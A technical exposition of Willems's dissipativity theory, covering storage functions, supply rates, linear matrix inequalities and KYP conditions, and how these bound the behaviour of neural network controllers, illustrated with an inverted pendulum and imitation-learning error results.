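# Dissipativity and storage functions as guarantees of bounded behaviour for neural network controllers

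## Neural networks in feedback loops and what bounded behaviour means

A dissipative system cannot store more energy than its surroundings supply. Control theorists generalise this energy to a storage function, which is any non-negative function of the system's state that never rises by more than a specified supply. Jan Willems set out the theory in 1972. Researchers now apply it to systems with neural network controllers because a single storage function can bound the effect of disturbances for every starting point in a region, whereas a simulation covers one starting point and one disturbance at a time.

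### A pendulum and its closed loop

The usual test machine is an inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight at its end that turns about a pivot, where a motor applies a torque. The task is to keep the rod upright, although gravity tips it over if it leans even slightly. The state x consists of the rod's angle θ from upright and its angular speed ω. The motor's torque u is the input, and the sensor readings y are the output. An unintended push, from wind or a faulty motor, is a disturbance d. Engineers call the physical system being controlled, here the rod and motor, the plant. The controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into torques. Machine-learning researchers call the controller a policy.

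Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, write the plant in continuous time as

$$\dot\theta=\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=-\frac{\mu}{m\ell^2}\,\omega+\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta+\frac{1}{m\ell^2}\bigl(\mathrm{sat}(u)+d\bigr).$$

The rod has mass m = 0.15 kg, length ℓ = 0.5 m and friction μ = 0.1 Nm·s/rad. The function sat limits the commanded torque to ±0.75 Nm, and the disturbance stays within ±0.075 Nm. Gravity exerts its largest torque, mgℓ ≈ 0.736 Nm, when the rod is horizontal, so without a disturbance the motor can just hold the rod there. If a steady disturbance of 0.075 Nm opposes the motor, only 0.675 Nm remains to counter gravity, and no controller can hold the rod still beyond about 67 degrees from upright.

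The controller here is a neural network. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write it layer by layer:

$$w^0=x,\qquad w^i=\phi(W^i w^{i-1}+b^i)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,L,\qquad u=W^{L+1}w^L+b^{L+1}.$$

The matrices W and vectors b hold the weights that training adjusts. The activation φ applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh(ν) or max(0, ν), to each entry. We write π(x) for the whole map from state to torque. Putting u = π(x) into the plant's equations gives the closed loop, in which the state determines the torque and the torque changes the state.

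A digital controller acts at intervals, so much of the literature works in discrete time. Euler's method, with a step of h = 0.01 s in the pendulum of Junnarkar and colleagues, turns the closed loop into

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+h\,\omega_k,\qquad \omega_{k+1}=\omega_k+h\Bigl[-\frac{\mu}{m\ell^2}\,\omega_k+\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta_k+\frac{1}{m\ell^2}\bigl(\mathrm{sat}(\pi(x_k))+d_k\bigr)\Bigr],$$

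or x_{k+1} = F(x_k, d_k) for short. A second formula, e_k = H(x_k, d_k), picks out the quantities whose size matters, here the angle and the speed. A controller with memory adds its own internal numbers to the state: theirs has two, so their closed loop has four state variables. An equilibrium is a state x_* that the undisturbed loop does not leave, F(x_*, 0) = x_*. For the pendulum it is the upright rod at rest.

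### Training, and what test runs leave open

In imitation learning, an expert supplies pairs of states and torques, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the network's torques match the expert's. The expert may be a person or a slower program. In *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), it was a numerical solver that worked through about 200,000 pendulum control problems laid out on a grid.

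Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The network acts, a formula scores each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total score, called the return. In the standard pendulum benchmark, the score for each step is −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001u², so the best possible return is zero. An episode lasts 200 steps of 0.05 s.

People mostly judge such a controller by its mean return over many test episodes. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for trajectories with very poor returns and then proved that these trajectories exist. They used interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with an interval certain to contain it, so rounding error cannot account for the result. Controllers with high mean returns still had many trajectories that stayed bad for a long time, and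 some were periodic orbits, which never end. Short algebraic formulas fitted to a trained network had this problem far more than deep networks did, although one deep network also had a proven periodic orbit.

Similar problems occur with physical pendulums. In the *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024), all ten trained controllers learned to swing the rod up, but one could not hold it up indefinitely. A trained controller can also perform asymmetrically on a mirror-symmetric task. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes one that earned more reward when the pendulum swung clockwise than counterclockwise, although the starting states were uniformly random.

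Any function fitted to finitely many examples will be inaccurate on some inputs, and feedback makes the errors worse. An image classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next picture, but when a controller applies a slightly wrong torque, it must then act from a slightly wrong state. Small errors therefore lead the loop towards states that the expert rarely or never visited, where the network's errors are likely to be larger. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) discusses this as covariate shift.

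In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) removed four of the twelve layers of a robot-arm controller and trained the remaining layers to copy the original. On recorded data, the copy reached 0.996 of the original's accuracy on gripper commands and matched it on the direction of movement. In closed-loop simulation, the original put an eggplant into a basket in 40 of 72 trials and the copy in none. When half of the copy's training data came from the original's own runs in the test environment, the copy succeeded in 18 of 36 trials, against 17 for the original. This is one case, and Jia claims only that such failures exist.

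Recovery of this kind is common. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), an air-hockey goalkeeper trained to copy a teacher policy saved 67.1% of shots, and 98.7% after one round of correction by the teacher. The best-known method is DAgger, short for data aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the engineer runs the learned controller, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Each round covers more of the states that matter, but only finitely many of them.

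How fast can an error grow in between? Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a one-dimensional example. Let x be a small deviation from the expert's path, with

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,\qquad \rho>1,\ \ \xi\in\{-1,+1\},$$

where the learner knows ρ but not the sign ξ. Near zero, any smooth controller that leaves x = 0 alone behaves like u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by ξρ + k. Whatever k the learner picks, one of the two signs makes this factor at least ρ in size, and the deviation grows exponentially. An expert who never strays from x = 0 supplies no data about the sign.

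Their theorems extend the idea to plants that are stable both by themselves and under the expert. For some families of such problems, every method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, memoryless controller meets at least one problem in the family where its error in operation grows like 1.05^H times the training error, where H is the number of steps. Over 200 steps that is a factor of about 17,000, though the bound stops growing at a cap. If the plant may be unstable without control, as the inverted pendulum is, the factor becomes 2^H for any controller and any method that never consults the expert again. These are constructed worst cases. For a 200-step task the 2^H construction needs a state of about 48 dimensions, so it does not show that imitation fails on a two-dimensional pendulum.

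Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices avoid the exponential growth in the lower bounds: committing to several actions at a time when the plant is stable by itself, and adding noise to the expert's actions during recording when it is not. Their guarantees cover only the average error over random starting states, so individual trajectories can still be bad. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the learned closed loop is itself stable, in a sense defined below, the error in operation is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. For someone who needs a guarantee, the question is then whether the loop is stable, and in which sense, rather than how the data were collected.

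### Four meanings of "bounded"

Convergence concerns the loop without disturbance. For some set R of starting states,

$$x_0\in\mathcal R,\ \ d_k=0 \text{ for all } k\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lim_{k\to\infty}x_k=x_*.$$

The largest such R is the region of attraction. Convergence alone does not quantify the effect of a disturbance. For example, a controller may bring the pendulum upright from 70 degrees in still air but fail from the same angle under a steady push.

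Invariance deals with the push directly. A set X of states is forward-invariant, for disturbances from a set D, if

$$x_0\in\mathcal X,\ \ d_k\in\mathcal D \text{ for all } k\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_k\in\mathcal X \text{ for all } k.$$

If X contains only angles below 60 degrees, the rod never falls. It may still swing back and forth inside X forever, so invariance does not guarantee convergence.

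A finite gain compares totals. "Energy" here means a sum of squares, and the requirement is that, for every number of steps K,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|e_k\|^2\;\le\;\gamma^2\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|d_k\|^2+\beta(x_0),$$

where β(x₀) is a non-negative allowance for the starting state, zero at the equilibrium. For a loop that starts at the equilibrium, the smallest γ that works is the L2 gain, the largest ratio of output to input when both are root sums of squares. A disturbance of finite energy then produces an output of finite energy. How much this is worth depends on γ. Junnarkar and colleagues set γ = 100 for their pendulum; with a constant disturbance of 0.075 Nm the inequality then allows a root-mean-square output of 7.5, in mixed units of radians and radians per second, and 7.5 radians is more than a full turn. In their certificate a separate invariance condition keeps the rod in place.

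Incremental stability compares two trajectories of the same loop, x and x′, with disturbances d and d′. For constants C ≥ 1 and 0 < ρ < 1,

$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\;\le\;C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|d_k-d'_k\|.$$

The effects of a different initial state and of each individual disturbance die away over time. Simchowitz and colleagues use "stable" in this sense in their result on learned loops, as do Zhang and colleagues. This is a strong requirement. If x′ stays at the equilibrium with no disturbance, the formula implies that x converges to the equilibrium from every initial state when there are no disturbances, and that the lasting effect of disturbances no larger than d̄ is at most C·d̄/(1−ρ).

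Many trained loops are not incrementally stable. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates how fast tiny differences between trajectories grow in simulated robots, and reports chaotic motion under every deep reinforcement learning method tried on four walking and running tasks. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee stability in these systems. If the estimates are correct, that conclusion holds for incremental stability. But a chaotic trajectory can stay inside a bounded set forever, so the finding does not rule out invariance, which may be all that a walking robot needs.

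### Lyapunov functions and matrix inequalities

All four definitions quantify over infinitely many trajectories, and nobody can solve for them one by one. Aleksandr Lyapunov's doctoral dissertation of 1892 contains the standard way out. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness s, with friction c, position q and velocity v, so that m·dv/dt = −sq − cv. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½sq². Differentiating and inserting the equation of motion gives

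$$\frac{dE}{dt}=mv\,\frac{dv}{dt}+sq\,v=v(-sq-cv)+sqv=-cv^2\le 0.$$

The energy never rises, whatever the starting state, and we did not have to solve the equation of motion to show this. A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that never increases along the trajectories of a system without outside input. Willems (2007) points out in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* that checking this requires only the function and the equations of motion. His example is a circuit with its terminals joined, whose stored energy falls by exactly the heat the resistors give off.

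A trajectory that starts with energy E₀ stays in the ellipse E ≤ E₀, a sublevel set of E, so the motion is bounded. Proving convergence takes a further argument, because dE/dt is zero whenever v is zero, even when the spring is stretched. The stretched spring then pulls the mass back into motion, so with c > 0 the mass can settle only at q = 0.

If an outside force d acts on the mass, the same calculation gives dE/dt = −cv² + vd. This is positive whenever the force pushes hard enough in the direction of motion, so the energy is no longer a Lyapunov function. Willems distinguishes closed systems, which run on their internal dynamics alone, from open systems, which the environment influences; Lyapunov functions apply to closed systems. The term vd is the power that the force delivers, and the dissipation inequality accounts for it by letting the stored quantity rise by no more than the supply.

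For the upright pendulum the mechanical energy is no help even without disturbances, since gravity's share of it is greatest at the very point where the rod should rest. Someone has to find another function. The usual candidate is a quadratic, V(x) = xᵀQx, with a symmetric matrix Q of unknown numbers. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite, written Q ⪰ 0, if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every x, and positive definite if the value is zero only at x = 0. In the two-by-two case

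$$\begin{bmatrix}a&b\\ b&c\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a\ge 0,\ \ c\ge 0,\ \ ac-b^2\ge 0.$$

For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, the derivative of V is xᵀ(AᵀQ + QA)x, so V is a Lyapunov function exactly when −(AᵀQ + QA) ⪰ 0. Set all the constants of the oscillator to one. With x = (q, v) the condition reads

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}2q_{12}&q_{12}+q_{22}-q_{11}\\ q_{12}+q_{22}-q_{11}&2(q_{22}-q_{12})\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0.$$

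Every entry is linear in the unknowns q₁₁, q₁₂ and q₂₂, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). The energy, with q₁₁ = q₂₂ = ½ and q₁₂ = 0, satisfies it, but the top left entry is zero because friction does no work when the velocity is zero. Choosing q₁₁ = 3, q₁₂ = 1 and q₂₂ = 2 instead makes the matrix twice the identity. Then V = 3q² + 2qv + 2v² decreases at the rate 2(q² + v²) everywhere except at rest, which proves convergence without the additional argument about the spring.

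Any weighted average of two solutions of an LMI is also a solution, so the solutions form a convex set. Standard software can search this set efficiently even when the matrices are large. In discrete time, the corresponding condition is Q − AᵀQA ⪰ 0, which is also linear in Q.

A loop with a neural network is nonlinear. An LMI cannot include the pendulum's sine, the torque limit or the activations directly, so quadratic inequalities replace them. In Yin and colleagues' stability test for a linear plant, the unknowns are the matrix of V and one non-negative multiplier for each activation. A solution proves convergence from every state in an ellipse. If the solver finds none, the loop may still be stable, because functions other than the network's activations also satisfy the inequalities.

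## The dissipation inequality and its storage functions

The energy of the mass and spring never rises faster than vd, the power that the outside force delivers. Willems's theory keeps the form of that statement and lets the energy and the power be almost anything. Take a system with state x, input d and output e,

$$\dot x=f(x,d),\qquad e=h(x,d).$$

A supply rate is a function s(d, e) that takes the place of the power. A storage function V(x) ≥ 0 takes the place of the energy, and it must satisfy the dissipation inequality

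$$V(x(t_1))\;\le\;V(x(t_0))+\int_{t_0}^{t_1}s\bigl(d(t),e(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

for every starting state, every input and all times t₀ ≤ t₁. A system that has a storage function for s is dissipative with respect to s. The mass and spring is dissipative with respect to vd, with the velocity as output and the energy E as storage function. The difference between the two sides is the heat from friction.

### From trajectories to a pointwise check

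The inequality ranges over all trajectories, which nobody can compute. But if V is differentiable, we can divide by t₁ − t₀ and let the interval shrink, which gives

$$\nabla V(x)\,f(x,d)\;\le\;s\bigl(d,h(x,d)\bigr)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }d,$$

where ∇V is the row of partial derivatives of V. Time has dropped out. Here x and d are just vectors of numbers, so the check needs no trajectories, as with a Lyapunov function. Integrating along any trajectory gives back the original inequality, so the two forms are equivalent, as van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, points out. He assumes throughout that solutions exist for all future time.

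For a discrete-time loop x_{k+1} = F(x_k, d_k) with output e_k = H(x_k, d_k), the condition is

$$V(F(x,d))-V(x)\;\le\;s\bigl(d,H(x,d)\bigr)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }d.$$

Summing the discrete-time dissipation inequality over K steps cancels every storage term except the first and the last. The storage function V need not be differentiable. The course text *Linear Matrix Inequalities in Control* omits the discrete-time version because no physical example comes to mind, but a plant under a digital controller is close enough to a physical example for this report.

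Both conditions must still hold for infinitely many pairs (x, d). When all the functions involved are linear or quadratic, algebra can verify the conditions for every pair at once. This does not work when f contains a neural network, and checking the conditions on a grid of test points does not prove that they hold between those points.

### Willems's circuit

Willems illustrates the definitions with a box that has two terminals. Inside, one branch between the terminals contains a resistor R_C and a capacitor C in series, and a second branch contains a resistor R_L and an inductor L in series. Let v be the voltage across the terminals, i the current flowing in, v_C the capacitor's voltage and i_L the inductor's current. Then

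$$L\,\frac{di_L}{dt}=v-R_Li_L,\qquad C\,\frac{dv_C}{dt}=\frac{v-v_C}{R_C},\qquad i=i_L+\frac{v-v_C}{R_C}.$$

The capacitor and the inductor hold the energy ½Cv_C² + ½Li_L². Differentiating it and inserting the equations gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Bigl(\tfrac12Cv_C^2+\tfrac12Li_L^2\Bigr)=vi-\frac{(v-v_C)^2}{R_C}-R_Li_L^2 .$$

The supply rate vi is the electrical power that enters at the terminals, and the other two terms are the power lost as heat in the resistors. When the component values are positive, the energy is a storage function. An observer outside the box can measure the supply with a voltmeter and an ammeter, but the storage depends on v_C and i_L, which are inside it.

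### Choosing the supply rate

Calling a system dissipative without naming the supply rate is uninformative, because with s = ‖d‖² + ‖e‖², the function V = 0 satisfies the inequality for every system, stable or not.

If input and output have the same number of entries, the supply rate dᵀe generalises electrical and mechanical power, and a system that is dissipative with respect to it is passive. The pendulum's rod without its controller is an example, with the total torque τ as input and the angular speed ω as output:

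$$E=\tfrac12m\ell^2\omega^2+mg\ell(1+\cos\theta),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\omega\tau-\mu\omega^2\le\omega\tau .$$

This same energy failed as a Lyapunov function for the upright rod, so the plant's passivity does not by itself help keep the rod up.

The supply rate for an L2 gain of at most γ is s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖². Adding up the discrete inequality gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|e_k\|^2\;\le\;\gamma^2\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|d_k\|^2+V(x_0)-V(x_K).$$

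Since V(x_K) ≥ 0, we can drop the last term. This leaves the finite-gain requirement for the pendulum loop, with V(x₀) as the allowance β(x₀) for the starting state, provided V is zero at the equilibrium.

Both supply rates are quadratic in d and e. David Hill and Peter Moylan, who extended the theory to nonlinear systems in the 1970s, wrote the general quadratic supply rate as

$$s(d,e)=e^\top Qe+2e^\top Sd+d^\top Rd .$$

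Supply is positive when it flows into the system, and Q weights the output while R weights the input. The roles of Q and R vary between texts, and *Linear Matrix Inequalities in Control* uses Q to weight the input and R to weight the output. From here on, Q denotes the output weight in the supply rate, and P is the matrix of a quadratic storage function V = xᵀPx.

| Property | Supply rate | Q | S | R |
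|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity | dᵀe | 0 | ½I | 0 |
| Input strict passivity | dᵀe − δ‖d‖² | 0 | ½I | −δI |
| Output strict passivity | dᵀe − ε‖e‖² | −εI | ½I | 0 |
| L2 gain at most γ | γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖² | −I | 0 | γ²I |

Here I is the identity matrix, and δ and ε are positive numbers. The properties overlap. Output strict passivity, for instance, implies a gain of at most 1/ε, because completing the square gives

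$$d^\top e-\varepsilon\|e\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Bigl(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\|d\|^2-\|e\|^2\Bigr),$$

and multiplying the storage function by 2/ε turns the right-hand side into the supply rate for that gain. Van der Schaft also describes an exact translation. Put a = (d + e)/√2 and b = (e − d)/√2. Then dᵀe = ½(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²), so a system is passive from d to e exactly when its gain from a to b is at most one, and the same storage function proves both.

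### Available storage and required supply

Consider Willems's circuit with all four components set to one, the capacitor charged to one volt, and no current in the inductor. The capacitor holds half a joule, but at most an eighth of a joule can leave through the terminals, because the resistors turn the rest into heat. The difference z = i_L − v_C obeys dz/dt = −z whatever the terminal voltage v is, and the terminal current is i = v + z. The power drawn from the circuit is therefore −v(v + z), which is largest at v = −z/2, where it equals z²/4. Since z shrinks like e^{−t}, the total energy drawn is at most z(0)²/8, which is an eighth of a joule because z(0) = −1.

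The available storage of a state is this largest extractable amount, for any system and any supply rate:

$$V_a(x)=\sup_{T\ge0,\;d(\cdot)}\;-\int_0^T s(d,e)\,dt,\qquad x(0)=x .$$

The available storage V_a is never negative, because the outsider may stop at T = 0. Willems proved in 1972 that a system is dissipative exactly when V_a is finite at every state. Van der Schaft gives a short proof. If a storage function V exists, then along any trajectory from x, V(x) plus the total supply up to time T is at least V(x(T)), which is at least zero. The outsider can therefore extract at most V(x), so V_a ≤ V and V_a is finite.

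For the converse, suppose that V_a is finite everywhere. One plan for extracting supply from x(t₀) is to apply some input until t₁ and then do the best possible from x(t₁). The best plan of all does at least as well, so

$$V_a(x(t_0))\;\ge\;-\int_{t_0}^{t_1}s(d,e)\,dt+V_a(x(t_1)).$$

Rearranged, this is the dissipation inequality, so V_a is itself a storage function, and the smallest one.

The required supply is the least amount that brings the system to a state x from a chosen ground state x\*:

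$$V_r(x)=\inf_{T\ge0,\;d(\cdot)}\;\int_{-T}^{0}s(d,e)\,dt,\qquad x(-T)=x_*,\quad x(0)=x .$$

This makes sense only if some input can drive the system from x\* to every other state, a condition known as reachability. Under it, V_r satisfies the dissipation inequality by the same argument, since one way to reach x(t₁) is to go through x(t₀) first. Now take a storage function V with V(x\*) = 0. Its inequality along any path from x\* to x says that V(x) is at most the supply spent on the way, so V ≤ V_r. That also makes V_r non-negative, hence a storage function, and altogether

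$$V_a(x)\;\le\;V(x)\;\le\;V_r(x).$$

Any weighted average of two storage functions is again a storage function, so there is usually a continuum of them between the two ends. The two ends coincide if the system is lossless (the dissipation inequality holds with equality) and inputs can drive it from x\* to any state and back. Hughes and Branford (2021), in *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis*, list this result among the theorems of the 1972 papers and also stress how much the upper bound depends on reachability.

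For example, when all the circuit's components equal one, z stays at zero from rest for every voltage, so no input leads from rest to a state with z ≠ 0, and the required supply there is infinite. The function qz² is a storage function whenever −2qz² ≤ v² + vz for all v and z, which holds for every q ≥ 1/8. The smallest of these is the available storage, and there is no largest. A controller with memory can create such unreachable states in a closed loop. A storage function may still exist, and the available storage is still a lower bound on it, but the required supply no longer gives a finite upper bound at those states to limit the search.

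A dissipative system need not have a ground state where the available storage is zero. *Cyclo-dissipativity revisited* (van der Schaft, 2020) gives the example dx/dt = d with output exp(x) and the passivity supply rate. The supply rate equals the rate of change of exp(x), so from a starting state x, an outsider who drives the state towards minus infinity can extract any amount up to exp(x). No state has zero available storage, and therefore no storage function is zero anywhere. If the outsider must return the state to 0, the extractable amount is only exp(x) − 1, which is negative for x < 0. Some texts define available storage with this return condition and some without it.

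### Storage without a lower limit

The proof that at most V(x) can be extracted used V ≥ 0 only to discard V(x(T)). Any lower bound on V would suffice, since adding a constant to V does not change the inequality. If V has no lower bound, the system is only cyclo-dissipative. The net supply is non-negative over any closed cycle, because the state returns to its starting point and the storage terms cancel. On other paths, there may be no limit on how much the system can deliver.

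The gravitational energy of two point masses a distance r apart is proportional to −1/r, which has no lower bound. For such systems, Willems prefers the weaker notion of dissipativity, which does not require the storage function to be bounded below. He also prefers it for thermodynamics, where the negative of the entropy can serve as storage and need not have a lower bound either.

For a controller the loss is serious. Consider dx/dt = x + d with output x, which runs away exponentially from any state but zero if nothing disturbs it. Try V = −x² with the supply rate for gain one:

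$$(d^2-x^2)-\dot V=d^2-x^2+2x(x+d)=(x+d)^2\ge0 .$$

If V can be negative, the dissipation inequality can hold everywhere even when the system has no finite gain. A computer search for a storage function must therefore impose V ≥ 0 as a separate constraint. This is easy to overlook because *Linear Matrix Inequalities in Control* uses "dissipative" for systems with any storage function, including negative ones.

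### Linear systems and the matrix inequality

For a linear system

$$\dot x=Ax+Bd,\qquad e=Cx+Dd,$$

the storage function V = xᵀPx changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x + 2xᵀPBd. Subtracting this from the quadratic supply rate leaves a quadratic expression in x and d together, and it is non-negative for all x and d exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite:

$$\begin{bmatrix}C^\top QC-A^\top P-PA & C^\top QD+C^\top S-PB\\ (C^\top QD+C^\top S-PB)^\top & R+D^\top S+S^\top D+D^\top QD\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad P\succeq0 .$$

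With B, C and D removed, only the Lyapunov condition on AᵀP + PA remains. The unknown P enters the inequality linearly, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), an acronym Willems traces to this problem. The supply rate also enters linearly, so with R = γ²I a solver can treat γ² as another unknown and minimise it while solving for P. This gives the smallest gain that a quadratic storage function can certify. In discrete time, P − AᵀPA replaces −AᵀP − PA, −AᵀPB replaces −PB, and the lower right block gains the term −BᵀPB.

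Restricting the search to quadratic storage functions misses nothing if the system is linear and controllable and the supply rate is quadratic. Controllable means that some input can drive the system from any state to any other in finite time. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in Control* shows that if such a system has any storage function for a quadratic supply rate, it has a quadratic one. The available storage and the required supply are optimal values of control problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and such optimal values are quadratic functions of the state. This is partly because doubling the initial state and the input doubles the whole trajectory and quadruples the supply, so V_a(2x) = 4V_a(x).

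A frequency test can replace the search for P. A sinusoidal input of frequency ω produces a sinusoidal output, scaled and shifted by the frequency response G(iω) = C(iωI − A)⁻¹B + D. By the lemma of Kalman, Yakubovich and Popov, a controllable system has a symmetric solution P exactly when

$$Q_\omega:=G^*QG+G^*S+S^\top G+R\succeq0\qquad\text{with }G=G(i\omega),$$

at every frequency where G(iω) exists, where the star marks the conjugate transpose. For the gain supply rate this says that no sinusoid comes out more than γ times larger. The lemma does not deliver P ⪰ 0. The runaway system dx/dt = x + d has |G(iω)| = 1/√(1 + ω²) ≤ 1, just as the stable system dx/dt = −x + d has, and only the sign of P tells them apart.

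Without controllability, the frequency test can fail even more plainly. Hughes and Branford compare the equations e = d, de/dt + e = dd/dt + d and de/dt − e = dd/dt − d, where dd/dt is the derivative of the input. All three have the frequency response 1, which passes the test for passivity. But the last equation permits the output exp(t) with the input −exp(t). On that trajectory the system delivers ½(exp(2t₁) − exp(2t₀)), which grows without limit. The frequency response doesn't show this instability because the common factor cancels.

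### A system with one state

Take dx/dt = −x + d with output e = x, and look for a storage function V = px² that certifies a gain of γ. The LMI is

$$\begin{bmatrix}2p-1&-p\\-p&\gamma^2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ p^2-2\gamma^2p+\gamma^2\le0 .$$

The quadratic has roots γ² ± √(γ⁴ − γ²). For γ < 1 the roots are not real, so no p satisfies the inequality. This is expected, because a constant input d holds the state at x = d, which makes the output as large as the input.

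For γ = 1 both roots equal one, and x² is the only quadratic storage function. The margin in the inequality is

$$(d^2-x^2)-\frac{d}{dt}x^2=(x-d)^2=\dot x^2 .$$

The system therefore dissipates only when its state moves, and slow movement dissipates little. Moving the state from x to zero at constant speed over a time T dissipates x²/T of the stored x² and allows the rest to be extracted. This loss approaches zero as T grows, so the available storage is x². Moving the state from zero to x in the same way requires x² plus the same loss, so the required supply is also x². Every storage function that vanishes at zero lies between the available storage and the required supply, so x² is the only one, even if non-quadratic functions are allowed.

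For γ = 2 the condition allows every p between 4 − √12 ≈ 0.54 and 4 + √12 ≈ 7.46. The lower end gives the available storage. "Extracting supply" here means producing output energy beyond four times the energy of the disturbance. Zero disturbance lets the state decay as e^{−t} and extracts x²/2. The disturbance that extracts the most is d ≈ 0.13x, which slows the decay to e^{−0.87t} and extracts 0.54x². The available storage is thus the smallest possible allowance β(x₀) for the starting state in the gain bound.

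The upper end gives the required supply. The input d ≈ 1.87x drives the state away from zero with the least supply, and the state then grows like e^{0.87t}. Reaching x this way from exactly zero would take infinite time, so real inputs can only approach 7.46x². Willems's 1972 results for passive linear systems follow the same pattern, as Hughes and Branford recount. If D + Dᵀ is invertible, both extreme storage functions solve the same quadratic matrix equation, the algebraic Riccati equation. The dynamics associated with the available storage do not grow, and those associated with the required supply do not decay.

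Some storage functions between the ends are not quadratic. For example, p can be 1 for negative x and 2 for positive x, because the pointwise condition holds on each side and the slopes agree at zero. The passivity supply rate allows only p = ½, because 2px(−x + d) ≤ xd must hold for every d, of either sign and any size. The rate of change of ½x² is xd − x², so the system is output strictly passive with ε = 1. Multiplying this storage function by 2/ε recovers x² and the gain of one.

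Euler's method with step h turns the system into x_{k+1} = (1 − h)x_k + hd_k. With the supply rate h(d² − x²), the function x² leaves the margin h(1 − h)(x − d)², so it remains a storage function for every step up to h = 1. It fails for larger steps because the loop can then amplify a disturbance. Although the undisturbed loop is stable up to h = 2, a disturbance that alternates between +1 and −1 produces an output of size h/(2 − h), which is 3 at h = 1.5.

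### The nonlinear conditions

Let the dynamics be nonlinear in the state but affine in the disturbance, that is

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)d,\qquad e=h(x).$$

For each fixed x, the supply rate minus the change in storage is a quadratic in d. A quadratic that is never negative is a sum of squares ‖ℓ + Wd‖² for some vector ℓ and matrix W, which may depend on x. Matching the terms without d, linear in d and quadratic in d gives the nonlinear Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov conditions:

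$$\nabla V f=h^\top Qh-\ell^\top\ell,\qquad \tfrac12\nabla V g=h^\top S-\ell^\top W,\qquad R=W^\top W .$$

A differentiable V ≥ 0 is a storage function exactly when such ℓ(x) and W(x) exist, and the dissipation rate is then ‖ℓ + Wd‖². For passivity, R is zero, so W is zero and the conditions reduce to ∇V f ≤ 0 and ∇V g = hᵀ. That is, the storage must not rise without input, and its slope in the input direction must equal the output. Because these conditions are explicit, one can also use them to project a learned f, g and h onto a dissipative model.

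For the gain supply rate it is simpler to insert the worst disturbance, d = gᵀ∇Vᵀ/(2γ²). This leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality

$$\nabla V f+\frac{1}{4\gamma^2}\,\nabla V\,g\,g^\top\nabla V^\top+h^\top h\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for all }x .$$

Quadratic storage functions no longer suffice here. For the system dx/dt = −x³ + d with output x³, the function V = ½x⁴ has slope 2x³. With γ = 1, the left side is −2x⁶ + x⁶ + x⁶ = 0, so the gain is at most one. For V = px², the left side is −2px⁴ + p²x²/γ² + x⁶, which is positive at large x for every choice of p and γ, so a search among quadratics would find no bound on the gain, even though the gain is one.

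The available storage is the smallest storage function, but computing it for a nonlinear system requires solving an optimal control problem from every state. In practice, people choose a family of candidate functions, such as quadratics, polynomials or neural networks, and search within it. If the search fails, the system may still be dissipative, with a storage function outside that family.

The pendulum loop has the required form, since the disturbance adds to the torque. With a controller π(x) that has no memory and the output (θ, ω), the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality becomes

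$$\nabla V(x)f(x)+\frac{1}{4\gamma^2m^2\ell^4}\Bigl(\frac{\partial V}{\partial\omega}\Bigr)^2+\theta^2+\omega^2\;\le\;0,$$

where f contains sat(π(x)). If the undisturbed loop can also rest at some other angle, f is zero there and the left side is positive, so no V satisfies the inequality at that state. A gain certificate for such a loop can hold only on a region around the upright position that excludes the other resting states, and it applies to a trajectory only for as long as the disturbance leaves the state inside.

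## What a storage function bounds and what it leaves unbounded

The dissipation inequality bounds only the value of V along a trajectory. To bound the state itself, such as the rod's angle, an engineer also needs to know that the supply stays bounded and that a small value of V implies a small state.

### Without a disturbance

If d = 0, the passivity supply rate dᵀe is zero and the gain supply rate is −‖e‖². Neither is positive, so V cannot rise and serves as a Lyapunov function for the undisturbed system. If V is also continuous and positive definite (zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else), the equilibrium is stable, meaning that a trajectory stays as close to it as we like if it starts close enough. Hughes and Branford list this result among Willems's 1972 theorems and note that the trajectory need not converge.

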